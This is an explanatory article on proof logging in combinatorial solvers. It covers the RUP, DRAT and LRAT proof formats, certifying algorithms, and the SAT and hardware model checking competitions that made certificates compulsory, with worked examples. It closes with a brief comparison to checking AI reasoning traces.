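# Proof logging in combinatorial solvers and its lessons for checkable AI reasoning

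## What a solver's proof log contains and how it is checked

A combinatorial solver is a program that reads a list of constraints on a set of variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that no such values exist. The simplest kind, the SAT (Boolean satisfiability) solver, uses variables that are either true or false. Each constraint is a clause, which is a list of literals (variables or negated variables), at least one of which must be true. The SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Optimization solvers have the harder task of finding the best solution, such as the cheapest timetable. Many solvers now write a proof log along with the answer. The log is a file of reasoning steps that a separate and much simpler program, the checker, reads before it accepts or rejects the answer.

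*Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues), a report on a June 2025 seminar, describes how engineers rely on solvers to verify control systems for trains and airplanes, and how planners use them in logistics, scheduling and disaster management. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) adds examples from computer security, where analysts use automated tools to show that a protocol admits no attack or that hardware leaks nothing through its timing. In such work, the analyst typically describes the system and the failure to rule out, and hopes for the answer "unsatisfiable", which means that the failure cannot happen in the system as described.

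A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all becomes infeasible well before n reaches 100. Solvers instead use elaborate search techniques, which work very well on large practical problems. These techniques also make the programs long and intricate, which leads to bugs.

### Which answers need a proof

When a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it prints an assignment, and a few lines of code can check that every clause contains a literal made true by that assignment. No single assignment can confirm the answer "unsatisfiable", which claims that all 2ⁿ assignments to the formula's n variables fail, so a user who doubts that answer needs a proof.

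The answer "optimal" combines a claim of satisfiability with a claim of unsatisfiability, as *The Refutation Gap* (2026) notes in its subtitle. The first claim is that a solution with a certain objective value exists, which can be confirmed by substituting the solution into the problem. The second is that no solution has a better value.

A small case shows how much the second half matters. In MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT, hard clauses must hold, each soft clause carries a weight, and the cost of an assignment is the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, print an instance with six variables and nine clauses:

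| Kind | Clause |
|---|---|
| Hard | x4 |
| Hard | x1 or x6 |
| Hard | x3 or x5 |
| Soft, weight 2 | not x1 |
| Soft, weight 2 | not x2 or not x3 |
| Soft, weight 1 | x1 or x4 |
| Soft, weight 3 | x2 or not x3 |
| Soft, weight 1 | x3 or not x5 or not x6 |
| Soft, weight 1 | x3 or not x2 or not x6 |

The true optimum is 1, but five solvers reported 2, including the top four of the exact track in the 2022 MaxSAT Evaluation, the field's annual competition. Each printed an assignment that satisfies the hard clauses and costs 2, so checking the assignment by substitution did not reveal the error. A sixth solver, EvalMaxSAT, found the optimum by making x4, x5 and x6 true and the rest false, which violates only the soft clause "x3 or not x5 or not x6".

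A short argument shows that no assignment has a cost below 1. Suppose an assignment violated no soft clause. Then x1 is false, and the hard clause "x1 or x6" makes x6 true. If x3 were true, one soft clause would force x2 to be true and another would force it to be false, so x3 is false and x5 must be true. Every literal of "x3 or not x5 or not x6" is then false, which contradicts the assumption. A proof log is an argument of this kind in a form a machine can follow. No such argument exists for the answer 2, because 2 is wrong.

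### Wrong answers, and why testing and verification fall short

Solvers and other mathematical software have a long record of wrong answers. When asked for the smallest x satisfying both x = 1 and x = 2, Mathematica 4.2 returned 2; for the largest, it reported that the problem was unbounded. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives this example and cites published cases in which popular linear-programming solvers failed because of rounding errors. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere fed solvers random formulas and found crashes, invalid assignments and wrong verdicts on satisfiability. *Combinatorial Solving with Provably Correct Results* (Bogaerts, McCreesh and Nordström) notes that even the best commercial solvers are sometimes wrong, and that some return "solutions" that violate the constraints.

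The newest cases date from November 2026. Philipp found that z3, a widely used solver that handles arithmetic and sets as well as true/false variables, returned "unsatisfiable" for three constraints on a set B: B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, B contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three. The solver clasp returned "unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions. On a related problem, it reported a solution as optimal but found a better one when run with a different setting.

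These cases come from deliberate searches for failures, often with unusual inputs, so they don't measure how often a solver errs in daily use. Philipp's clasp defect, for instance, affects only programs that reach clasp in its intermediate format without passing through the usual front end. But a user who gets an important "unsatisfiable" result cannot tell whether the input triggered such a defect.

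More testing reduces failures but does not eliminate them. Paxian and Biere generated millions of small random instances and found failures in almost all of the 43 MaxSAT solvers they tried. After the organizers of the 2024 competition required every entrant to pass a suite of instances that had caused trouble, the average fell from 6.6 failures per solver to 3.0. Without a proof, testers can only estimate the true optimum by taking the best solution that any solver found, so they miss errors that all the solvers share. In the nine-clause example, a majority vote among the six solvers would have chosen the wrong answer. McCreesh, in *Is Your Combinatorial Search Algorithm Telling the Truth?*, says that extensive testing uncovers only superficial bugs.

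The other traditional remedy is to prove the solver itself correct using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs down to the axioms. *Formal Verification of Romanov's Triplet Logic* (2026) lists several verified SAT solvers, one of which, IsaSAT, comes near the speed of unverified solvers on some benchmarks. But *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) argues that verification generally reduces performance, which is what made solvers useful. Bjørner and colleagues judge that the techniques in the best current solvers are far beyond what formal verification can handle. They add that even a fully verified solver runs on hardware that can fail, and that some failures are unavoidable in large computations.

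### Certifying algorithms

Proof logging makes it possible to check a solver's answer without establishing that the solver is correct. McConnell and colleagues call the general idea a certifying algorithm. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns only an output y, while a certifying algorithm also returns a witness w. A checker reads the triple (x, y, w) and accepts it only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

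The first example McConnell and colleagues give concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A graph is bipartite if one can color its points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no. A certifying program also returns a witness, which is evidence that its answer is correct. If the answer is yes, the witness is the coloring, and the checker confirms that each line joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colors would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of lines, so the loop proves that the graph is not bipartite. The user doesn't need to know why every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop, or how the program found it. McConnell and colleagues require that the checker be a simple program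 and that a user can easily see why a valid witness proves the answer.

Mehlhorn and Näher came to the idea of certifying algorithms after finding a bug in their own software library, LEDA. Its planarity test, which decides whether a graph can be drawn without lines crossing, used an algorithm known to be correct, but the program declared some planar graphs non-planar. In the next version they made the test certifying, meaning that it also output evidence that could be used to check each answer.

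For a solver the routine has four steps:

1. Run the solver on the problem.
2. Collect the answer and the proof log.
3. Give the problem, the answer and the log to the checker.
4. Use the answer only if the checker accepts.

A SAT solver's witness is the assignment when it returns "satisfiable" and the proof log when it returns "unsatisfiable". The log needs a rule for what counts as a valid step.

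### Unit propagation and the RUP rule

The usual rule builds on unit propagation, the simplest inference that SAT solvers make. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the remaining literal must be true. Unit propagation sets that literal to true and repeats the step for any other clause that now has a single unassigned literal and no true ones. It stops when nothing changes or when some clause has only false literals, which is a contradiction. The procedure is fast and involves no guessing.

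A log for an unsatisfiable formula is a list of new clauses, each of which must pass a test called reverse unit propagation (RUP). To test a new clause C, the checker assumes that every literal of C is false and runs unit propagation on F, the original formula together with all clauses added by earlier lines. If this produces a contradiction, C is a RUP clause and the checker adds it to F. In symbols, the condition is F ∧ ¬C ⊢₁ ε, where ⊢₁ stands for unit propagation and ε for the empty clause.

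The test is valid because unit propagation sets a literal only when no other choice is left. If some assignment satisfied F and made C false, propagation would derive only values that this assignment already has, so it could never reach a clause with all literals false. If it does reach one, every assignment that satisfies F must also satisfy C. The last line of the log is the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy because it has no literals. When the checker adds this clause by the same test, it has shown that the original formula is unsatisfiable.

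RUP suits solvers because they produce RUP clauses anyway. The leading type of SAT solver guesses values, propagates, and, when it meets a contradiction, works out which combination of values caused it. It then stores a new clause that forbids the combination, so that it avoids the same contradiction later. McCreesh notes that all clauses learned this way are RUP clauses, so the solver can write the log by printing each clause as it stores it. Heule and Biere report in the 2014 survey *Satisfiability Solvers* that this took only small code changes in MiniSat and Glucose, two well-known solvers. Some solving techniques do not fit the RUP rule, so the standard format DRAT adds a stronger rule, while the format VeriPB replaces clauses with linear inequalities.

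### A proof of three lines

Heule and Biere use a formula with three variables, a, b and c, and six clauses. Solvers read such formulas from a plain text file in which the variables become 1, 2 and 3, a minus sign marks negation, and a zero ends each line.

| No. | Clause | Line in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not b or c | -2 3 0 |
| 2 | a or c | 1 3 0 |
| 3 | not a or b | -1 2 0 |
| 4 | not a or not b | -1 -2 0 |
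| 5 | a or not b | 1 -2 0 |
| 6 | b or not c | 2 -3 0 |

No assignment satisfies all six clauses. Unit propagation alone cannot show this, because every clause has two open literals and propagation needs a clause with only one to start. The missing steps are in the proof log, which consists of the lines "-2 0", "3 0" and "0". These stand for the clause "not b", the clause "c" and the empty clause.

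The first line of the proof is "not b". To check it, the checker assumes that b is true. Clause 4 then has one unassigned literal left, so a must be false. This makes both literals in clause 5 false, which is a contradiction, so the checker adds "not b" as clause 7.

The second line is "c". The checker assumes that c is false. By clause 1, b must then be false, and by clause 2, a must be true. This contradicts clause 3, which requires that a be false or b be true, so the checker adds "c" as clause 8.

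The third line is the empty clause. It has no literal to negate, so the checker only propagates. Clause 7 makes b false and clause 8 makes c true, so both literals of clause 6 are false. The checker adds the empty clause, which completes the proof.

The log did not mention clauses 4 and 5 at the first line, so the checker had to find them. A program that looks through the formula after assuming b will also notice that clause 1 makes c true, which is correct and plays no part in the contradiction. With six clauses the detour costs nothing, but a checker that must propagate through millions of clauses for each new line does a great deal of searching. The solver can spare it the search by listing the clauses that each step uses:

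| Step | New clause | Clauses used | Effect, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | not b | 4, 5 | a becomes false; clause 5 fails |
| 8 | c | 1, 2, 3 | b becomes false; a becomes true; clause 3 fails |
| 9 | empty | 7, 8, 6 | b becomes false; c becomes true; clause 6 fails |

With these hints, the checker goes to clause 4, confirms that exactly one literal is unassigned, and makes it true. It then goes to clause 5, confirms that every literal is false, and stops. Heule and Biere give the last list as 6, 7, 8, in a format whose checker sorts the entries itself. LRAT, a version of DRAT with hints, requires the clauses to be listed in the order they are used, so the list becomes 7, 8, 6. More than one list of hints can work. At step 8, the list 7, 2, 3 is also valid because clause 7 already makes b false. With that list, the proof doesn't use clause 1, which shows that the other five clauses are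 contradictory without it.

Heule and Biere write that proofs with hints, which name the clauses used to derive each new clause, are much larger but easier and faster to check. Such proofs are also harder to produce, because the solver has to keep track of the clauses it used instead of only printing the new one.

The same example shows how a checker catches a faulty solver. Suppose the input contains only clauses 1 to 5, but a bug makes the solver act as if clause 6 were there too. The solver answers "unsatisfiable" and writes the same three lines. The checker, which reads the real input, accepts the first two lines as before, since neither needs clause 6. At the third line, b becomes false, c becomes true, clause 3 forces a to be false, and propagation stops without a contradiction. The checker correctly rejects the proof, because setting a and b to false and c to true satisfies all five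 clauses.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

The rest of the arrangement depends on the checker being sound, which means that it never accepts a false answer. A checker for RUP proofs is sound by the argument above, provided that the program carries out the test as described.

Completeness, the converse property, means that every correct answer has some proof the checker accepts. RUP is complete in principle. McCreesh observes that even a plain backtracking search generates a RUP proof if it records the negation of its guesses each time it backtracks, and such a search always finishes on an unsatisfiable formula. However, the proof may be far too long to write down. The solver must also still write an adequate log. For the six-clause formula, a checker rejects a log that contains only the line "0", even though the conclusion is true, because propagation on the original clauses never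 starts.

Soundness matters more than completeness in a checker. Philipp does not list completeness among the goals for a set of new checkers, because rejecting a correct proof reduces coverage but never compromises soundness. A rejection therefore means that the claim has not been shown, not that it is false. *The Refutation Gap* reports that proofs from the solver CaDiCaL, obtained through a standard Python interface, failed the check with the message "no conflict", while those from another solver, Glucose, passed. Switching solvers fixed this and made no measurable difference to speed on problems of that size. Still, if a checker often rejects good answers, users may stop checking altogether.

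The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted answer to be correct. Proof logging removes the solver from this base. The base still includes the checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, the machine that runs it, and the code that reads the input file. Philipp describes a new solver, Sundance, that ignored input commands that cancel earlier assumptions. It answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a valid proof, but for a different problem from the one it was given. A checker catches this kind of error only if it reads the original input independently and checks the proof against it. Before the solver runs, another program usually translates the original problem description into variables and constraints. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) observes that verification researchers have given this translation little attention. If the translation is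 wrong, a proof that passes the check will be about the wrong formula.

Within these limits the guarantee is strong. Bjørner and colleagues state that it covers the correctness of the answer, whatever the state of the algorithm that found it. An accepted proof shows that a particular formula is unsatisfiable, but it gives no assurance about the solver's next run. The checker examines the lines of the log without regard to where they came from, so the guarantee holds even if the solver has bugs, its compiler is faulty, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory during the search. A sound checker rejects any invalid step these faults produce, and if every step is valid, the answer is still correct. A third party who has the problem, the answer and the log can repeat the check years later without access to the solver. Proof logging also helps developers, because a rejected step exposes unsound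 reasoning even when the final answer happens to be right.

An AI model that works in ordinary language can likewise write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside its answer. There is usually no fixed rule like RUP that a program could use to accept or reject each step, and the written steps may not be the ones that led the model to its answer.

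## How the SAT competitions made proofs compulsory

A proof log protects users only if solver developers agree to produce one. For SAT solvers, the pressure came from the SAT Competition, a regular contest in which the organizers run research groups' solvers on several hundred formulas under a time limit. Between 2007 and 2016, the organizers changed proof logging from an optional extra that earned no reward to a requirement for entering the main contest.

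### Resolution proofs and clausal proofs

Two ways of recording a proof appeared in 2003, each tied to a leading solver of the time. Zhang and Malik had the solver zChaff write resolution proofs, which state how the solver derived each new clause from earlier ones. Goldberg and Novikov, the developers of BerkMin, proposed clausal proofs, which list only the new clauses. The RUP test goes back to their paper, according to *DRUP checker*, the University of Texas at Austin's documentation for a later checking program.

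Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. From "not a or not b" and "a or not b" it yields "not b", because one of the two clauses can hold only if b is false, whichever value a has. In the six-clause formula used earlier, deriving the clause "c" takes two steps. "a or c" and "not a or b" give "b or c", which together with "not b or c" gives "c". A resolution proof lists the clauses that the solver combined, so the checker only has to repeat the combination. A clausal proof records only the result, "c", and the checker must use unit propagation to find why it follows.

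The difference matters because a SAT solver may learn more than 50,000 clauses per second, a figure that came up at the 2025 seminar described by Bjørner and colleagues, and each new clause can depend on many others. The organizers of the 2013 competition set out the trade-off for entrants in the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013):

| | Resolution proof | RUP proof |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Fast | Can be too slow for the time limit |
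| Size | Can exceed the 100 GB limit | Typically small |
| Changing the solver | Hard | Easy, typically about 10 lines of code |

Slow checking mattered less than it might seem, because the organizers supplied the computers and needed only one good checker. But each team had to change its own solver, and could decline to do so as long as proofs were optional. Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel (2011), in *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition*, explained that the RUP format was meant to let authors "retro-fit" some verification output without too much trouble. The format also allowed ways of deriving clauses other than resolution, so an author with an unusual technique can often print the resulting clauses without translating it into resolution steps.

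Checking also became faster once solvers reported the clauses they deleted. A solver regularly deletes learned clauses that no longer seem useful, since propagating through all of them would slow it down. A checker that receives only the new clauses keeps them all and gets slower as the proof goes on. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler therefore proposed DRUP, a format in which a line beginning with "d" marks a clause for the checker to delete. Solver authors only had to print this extra line wherever their program already deleted a clause.

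The University of Texas at Austin page offered a fast DRUP checker and a RUP checker of just over 100 lines. It also supplied patches for MiniSat and Glucose. Users could get a proof from a patched solver by adding a file name to the command that started it.

### From an optional track to a rule

The organizers ran a separate certified track for unsatisfiable formulas in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and entry was voluntary. In 2011, Järvisalo and colleagues still described the track as experimental and offered neither prizes nor an official ranking. Van Gelder, who ran it, accepted several proof formats and also invited people to submit proof checkers. The track's experimental status in 2011 suggests that proof logging was not yet normal practice.

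In the main track of the 2011 competition, a solver that answered "unsatisfiable" did not have to print anything more. The organizers disqualified solvers for false "unsatisfiable" answers, but they could detect one only if someone had found a satisfying assignment. A false "unsatisfiable" would have counted as a success on a formula that no other solver could solve, which is also the kind of formula on which a solver gains most over its rivals.

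In 2013, the organizers required proofs in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. Entrants could submit a resolution proof, a DRUP proof or a BDRUP proof. BDRUP is a variant of DRUP for solvers that work through a tree of cases, and its proofs are simple to convert to DRUP. Every entrant chose a format based on RUP, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). The organizers then accepted only one format, DRAT. Since every DRUP proof is also a DRAT proof, teams that had already added logging did not have to change anything.

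The requirement reached the main track in 2016, according to *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) and *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025). But the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) announced that "this year" all participants in the main track would have to supply certificates, and the organizers published the same sentence in 2021. The rule could not have been new in both years, so the sentence must be left over from an earlier competition.

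Other details in the fullest version of the rules point to the 2016 competition. The organizers wrote that the format was the same as in 2014, and they introduced a compressed version because a few proofs in 2014 had exceeded 100 GB. The next full competition after 2014 was in 2016, since 2015 had only a SAT Race, a scaled-down event. Biere and colleagues also give 2016 as the year, citing the organizers' overview, *SAT Competition 2016* (2017) by Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo. The rules also mention 2013, but that date applies only to the unsatisfiable tracks.

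### What entrants stood to gain or lose

Adding RUP logging took a typical entrant little work. Järvisalo and colleagues noted that developers had often improved MiniSat by changing only a few lines, and that most recent advances in solvers of its type took fewer than ten lines. RUP logging was therefore about as much work as a typical competitive improvement, and a patch already existed for anyone building on MiniSat or Glucose.

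One wrong answer disqualifies a solver from all awards under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. The organizers mark disqualified solvers on the results page, and a team cannot withdraw its solver after the deadline for final versions. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists an incorrect proof as another ground for disqualification. A solver may always answer "unknown" and lose credit only for that formula, so a team with doubts about a new technique had good reason to test it against a checker before the deadline.

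In 2025, the organizers gave solvers 5,000 seconds for each formula and gave the checking programs nine times as long, 45,000 seconds (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). Checking time does not affect a solver's score unless the checker runs out of time. The formula then counts as unsolved, and every unsolved formula is scored as 10,000 seconds, twice the solver's time limit.

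In 2024, the organizers found no wrong certificates in the main track, and so no buggy solvers. Checking timed out on 2 proofs with the checker GRAT, 17 with DPR-trim and 25 with VeriPB. These counts are not a fair comparison of the checkers, because different solvers used them on different proofs. They do show that the practical risk to an honest entrant had shifted from being wrong to producing a proof that took too long to check.

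### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Entrants no longer have to use DRAT. In 2025, 26 sequential solvers competed on 400 formulas, and each team chose one of three ways to have its proofs checked: cake_lpr, GRAT, or VeriPB with its verified counterpart CakePB. All three ended in a verified checker, meaning one that has been proved correct in a proof assistant.

The SAT Competition's 2026 rules keep the choice of three routes (*Output Format*, 2026). The solver writes its proof to a file called "proof.out", which dpr-trim, gratgen or veripb reads first, depending on the route. The organizers also link to a description of a fourth verified checker, by Codel, Avigad and Heule, but do not include it among the choices. In the main track, a solver must also supply a satisfying assignment as evidence when a formula is satisfiable.

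Codel and colleagues reported that checking now takes roughly as long as solving, and that LRAT proofs are much faster to check because they include hints. They asked whether the competition should add a track that ranks entrants by combined solving and checking time. Clausal proofs became popular because they let solver authors leave the extra work to the checker. Such a track would give authors a reason to do some of that work themselves by recording hints, since their score would suffer if the checker had to search.

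The proof requirement still does not cover the fastest systems. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* for 2026 requires a satisfying assignment for satisfiable formulas in the parallel track, where one solver runs on many processor cores, but no proof for unsatisfiable ones. The parallel-track winner, mallob-quick, solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each, while the main-track winner solved 276 within 5,000 seconds each.

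These figures come from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob. The group also entered a version that checked its proofs while it ran, which performed significantly worse. Checking may not account for the whole gap, because this version used CaDiCaL as its underlying solver instead of Kissat. Users of parallel solvers still have to choose between the fastest available answer and one with a proof.

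### The hardware model checking competition

Hardware model checking, a related field, shows the effects of compulsory proofs more clearly because its competition organizers studied them. The task is to decide whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state, such as two trains' signals both showing green. The program that decides this is called a model checker, but it corresponds to the solver, not the proof checker.

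The Hardware Model Checking Competition began in 2007. It paused after the 2020 edition and resumed in 2024, when the organizers required certificates for every answer in the track for circuits described gate by gate. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule and its results.

If a model checker finds that a circuit is unsafe, its certificate is a sequence of inputs that a simulator can replay to reach a bad state. The answer "safe" is harder to certify because a circuit can run forever. An inductive invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, can certify it. If the invariant also excludes every bad state, it proves safety for runs of any length. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 and returns from 6 to 0, and the bad state is 7. The property "the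 counter is even" is an inductive invariant that excludes 7. The property "the counter is not at 7" is too weak to be inductive, because it allows 5, and the next step from 5 would reach 7.

The competition's certificate for a safe circuit is a second circuit, the witness circuit, with such an invariant built in. The certificate checker, Certifaiger, uses five SAT problems and one quick structural check to confirm that the witness circuit can simulate every run of the original, that its invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves the invariant, and that the invariant excludes the original bad states. Certifaiger relies on the solver Kissat to solve the SAT problems, so the trusted base is larger than for a simple RUP proof. Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified certificate checker as a goal.

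Participation rose from three model checkers in 2020 to nine in 2024. Participants told the organizers that the new rules had made the competition fairer, and that writing a correct model checker took much more effort than adding certificates. The rise is weak evidence that the mandate attracted entrants, because four years had passed and three of the nine programs were variants of one, ncip. The mandate did not empty the competition, but it did exclude abc, an industrial-strength program that had dominated this type of track since 2008, because abc could not produce certificates.

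To see whether certificates had slowed the programs, the organizers ran the 2024 winner, ric3, against the 2020 version of abc on the 2020 competition's hardware. Each program had one hour per circuit. They also ran ric3 with certificate checking included in the hour.

| Circuits | ric3 | ric3 with checking | abc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 set (324) | 297 solved | 296 solved | 261 solved |
| 2024 set (319) | 243 solved | 242 solved | 227 solved |

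Most of ric3's lead over abc comes from newer algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of certification. Comparing ric3 with and without checking does, and with checking it solved one fewer circuit in each set. Froleyks and colleagues found no measurable slowdown from writing the certificates. Checking had a larger effect on easy problems. Within the first 30 seconds on the 2024 set, abc kept up with the checked version of ric3.

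In the competition, checking all of ric3's certificates added 34% to its total time. For the other programs, checking added between 2% and 66%, and no check reached the ten-hour limit. The witness circuits were typically only 1.74 times the size of the original circuit. One had more than 7 million gates for an original circuit of fewer than 2,000, but checking it still took less time than the model checker had needed to solve the problem.

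The certificates exposed many errors, most of them before the competition started. The organizers tested the submitted model checkers on many randomly generated circuits, and at first every model checker produced invalid certificates. The organizers reduced the failing circuits to minimal examples and sent these to the developers. After that, most of the model checkers passed thousands of tests.

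During the competition, 44 of 1,536 certificates (just under 3%) were still invalid. The program supercar produced 20 of these, all supposed paths to a bad state. For 8 of the 20, another model checker had proved the circuit safe, so supercar's answer was wrong as well as its certificate. The organizers counted a circuit with an invalid certificate as unsolved but did not disqualify the program, a milder penalty than in the SAT Competition.

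The rule stayed in force in the second year. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that 32 of 1,825 certificates in the gate-level tracks were invalid, and that checking took 33 hours against 900 hours of solving. Six programs competed in the safety track, two fewer than the year before. The organizers also ran a version of abc outside the contest. It solved 255 circuits, as many as the third-place program, and would have contended for a medal without the rule, but only 80 of its answers came with a valid certificate.

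In the tracks that describe circuits at a higher level, entrants so far have to certify only unsafe circuits. Preiner and colleagues plan to make certificates for safe circuits compulsory in these tracks too.

### How far the requirement should reach

Other competitions have moved more slowly. Froleyks and colleagues report that the MaxSAT Evaluation first requested proofs in 2024, and that few solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which extend SAT with "for all" and "there exists", can produce certificates. They also found no universal standard in the contests for first-order theorem provers and for SMT solvers, which combine true/false variables with arithmetic and other theories. The rules of SMT-COMP (2026), the contest for SMT solvers, include a track for validating satisfying assignments. In these fields a single solver combines many kinds of reasoning, so a ten-line patch can't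 add proof logging as it did for MiniSat.

At a panel discussion during the June 2025 seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, McCreesh took the strictest position, that claiming to have a faster solver without implementing proof logging should not be socially acceptable. This is a reasonable position because a bug that makes a solver skip part of its search also makes it faster. A measured speedup may therefore come from unsound reasoning, and a comparison without proofs cannot show whether it does.

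The moderator, Nordström, raised the objection that VeriPB is too complicated for most people to use. McCreesh answered that authors usually need to understand only part of it. He also said that a master's student had added proof logging to a solver for the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph.

Other panelists were less sure that the burden is small. Barbosa spoke of the "immense pain" of making the SMT solver cvc5 produce proofs, and thought proofs should contain less detail so that developers could generate them more easily. Gleixner, who works on optimization solvers, expected demand for certified answers in some applications but not all, and saw little commercial incentive. He suggested starting with cases such as kidney exchanges and auctions with legal fairness requirements, where people have a reason to care that the answer is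 correct.

The participants then discussed whether undergraduate courses should teach that every algorithm ought to be certifying, and they generally thought this would be too extreme. Elegant certifying algorithms are a minority, and for many algorithms nobody has a practical way to certify the result. A proof log also does not always follow the theoretical argument for why an algorithm works. The participants did not want authors to ignore certification altogether, but they thought it would be too radical to ban algorithms without it.

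This is compatible with a narrower version of McCreesh's standard that applies to claims about speed in fields that already have a usable proof format. SAT solving is one such field, and the competition's record supports him because sequential solvers kept competing under the mandate and it created little direct extra work for authors. The standard is harder to apply to a field such as SMT solving, where it would penalize authors for the lack of a common format, a problem that no single team can solve.

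Even in SAT solving, a strict proof requirement can exclude a good technique because no one has yet worked out how to generate proofs for it. The organizers have dealt with this by running separate tracks. Seven solvers entered the 2024 No-Limits track, although Heule and colleagues noted that some of them had published their source code and produced correct proofs, and asked why they had not entered the main track. The 2026 Experimental track accepts techniques that certificate generation does not yet support. To win an award there, a solver must outperform "any of the top three solvers" of the main track, where proofs are compulsory.

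## Solving techniques that the proof format could not express

A proof format's designer has to decide how much a single line of proof may do. If every line must be a very simple inference, a solver has to write out each sophisticated step as a long series of simple ones. Gocht and Nordström (2022), in *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs*, note that this can cause an exponential slowdown. If a line may use a powerful rule, proofs stay short, but the checker becomes more complicated and its users have to trust more code. For SAT solving, the compromise was the DRAT format, which combines RUP steps with one stronger rule. DRAT covers nearly everything that ordinary SAT solvers do, but three valuable techniques remained very hard to express in it: parity reasoning, counting and symmetry breaking.

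### The RAT rule

RUP accepts only clauses that the formula implies, so a RUP step never removes a solution. Some solving techniques do remove solutions, but they always leave at least one if any existed. This is enough for a proof of unsatisfiability, because if the new formula has no solution, the old one had none either.

DRAT allows such steps through a rule called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). Let C be the new clause, F the current formula, and l a literal of C, called the pivot. The checker finds every clause D in F that contains ¬l, the negation of l. For each one, it assumes that all literals of C and all literals of D other than ¬l are false. If unit propagation reaches a contradiction every time, the checker adds C. In symbols, the condition for each D is F ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬(D \ {¬l}) ⊢₁ ε.

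Heule and Biere explain why this is safe. Suppose an assignment satisfies F but makes C false. Making l true satisfies C and can break only clauses containing ¬l. Each of those clauses contains another true literal, because assuming otherwise led to a contradiction in the test. The changed assignment therefore satisfies both F and C.

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, illustrate the rule with an unsatisfiable formula of eight clauses:

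| No. | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | x1 or x2 or not x3 |
| 2 | not x1 or not x2 or x3 |
| 3 | x2 or x3 or not x4 |
| 4 | not x2 or not x3 or x4 |
| 5 | not x1 or not x3 or not x4 |
| 6 | x1 or x3 or x4 |
| 7 | not x1 or x2 or x4 |
| 8 | x1 or not x2 or not x4 |

The proof begins by adding the clause "x1", which passes the RAT test but is not a RUP step, because setting x1 to false leaves two unassigned literals in each of clauses 1, 6 and 8, so propagation never starts. In LRAT, the version of DRAT with hints, the line is "9 1 0 -2 6 8 -5 1 8 -7 6 1 0". The 9 is the number of the new clause, the 1 is its only literal, and the first 0 ends the clause. Each negative number then identifies a clause that contains "not x1", and the positive numbers after it list the clauses to use in propagation.

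| Clause with "not x1" | Assumed, along with x1 false | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x2 true, x3 false | Clause 6 makes x4 true; clause 8 fails |
| 5 | x3 true, x4 true | Clause 1 makes x2 true; clause 8 fails |
| 7 | x2 false, x4 false | Clause 6 makes x3 true; clause 1 fails |

All three cases end in a contradiction, so the checker adds "x1". Two RUP steps, "x2" and the empty clause, complete the proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also print a proof of the same formula that uses only RUP steps, and it has five new clauses instead of three.

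An unsatisfiable formula implies every clause, so this example doesn't show a clause that removes solutions. Heule and Biere give a smaller example that does, using the formula "a or b". RAT allows adding the clause "not a or not b", which excludes the solution in which both variables are true and leaves the two in which exactly one is true.

RAT also lets a solver introduce new variables. Heule and Biere start with six clauses that pair each of a, b and c with each of d and e. They show how a solver can replace these with five clauses that use a new variable f: "f or a", "f or b", "f or c", "not f or d" and "not f or e". New variables act as abbreviations and make the proof system extremely powerful in theory.

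Unlike a RUP step, which stays valid when the formula gains clauses, a RAT step can fail because of a single additional clause that contains the negated pivot. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) report this problem in their description of their entries for that year's SAT Competition. A solver can safely make a literal true if the literal's negation appears nowhere in the problem, and it may ignore learned clauses when it looks for the negation. DRAT does not distinguish learned clauses from the others, so the checker can reject the step even though the solver's answer is correct.

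### Parity, counting and symmetry

A parity constraint requires an odd number, or an even number, of certain variables to be true. Such constraints are common in cryptography. A solver can treat them as equations in which 1 + 1 = 0 and add them up. Suppose that exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. As equations, these are x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. Each variable appears twice, so adding the equations cancels them all and leaves 0 = 1. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, does this systematically and quickly for thousands of equations.

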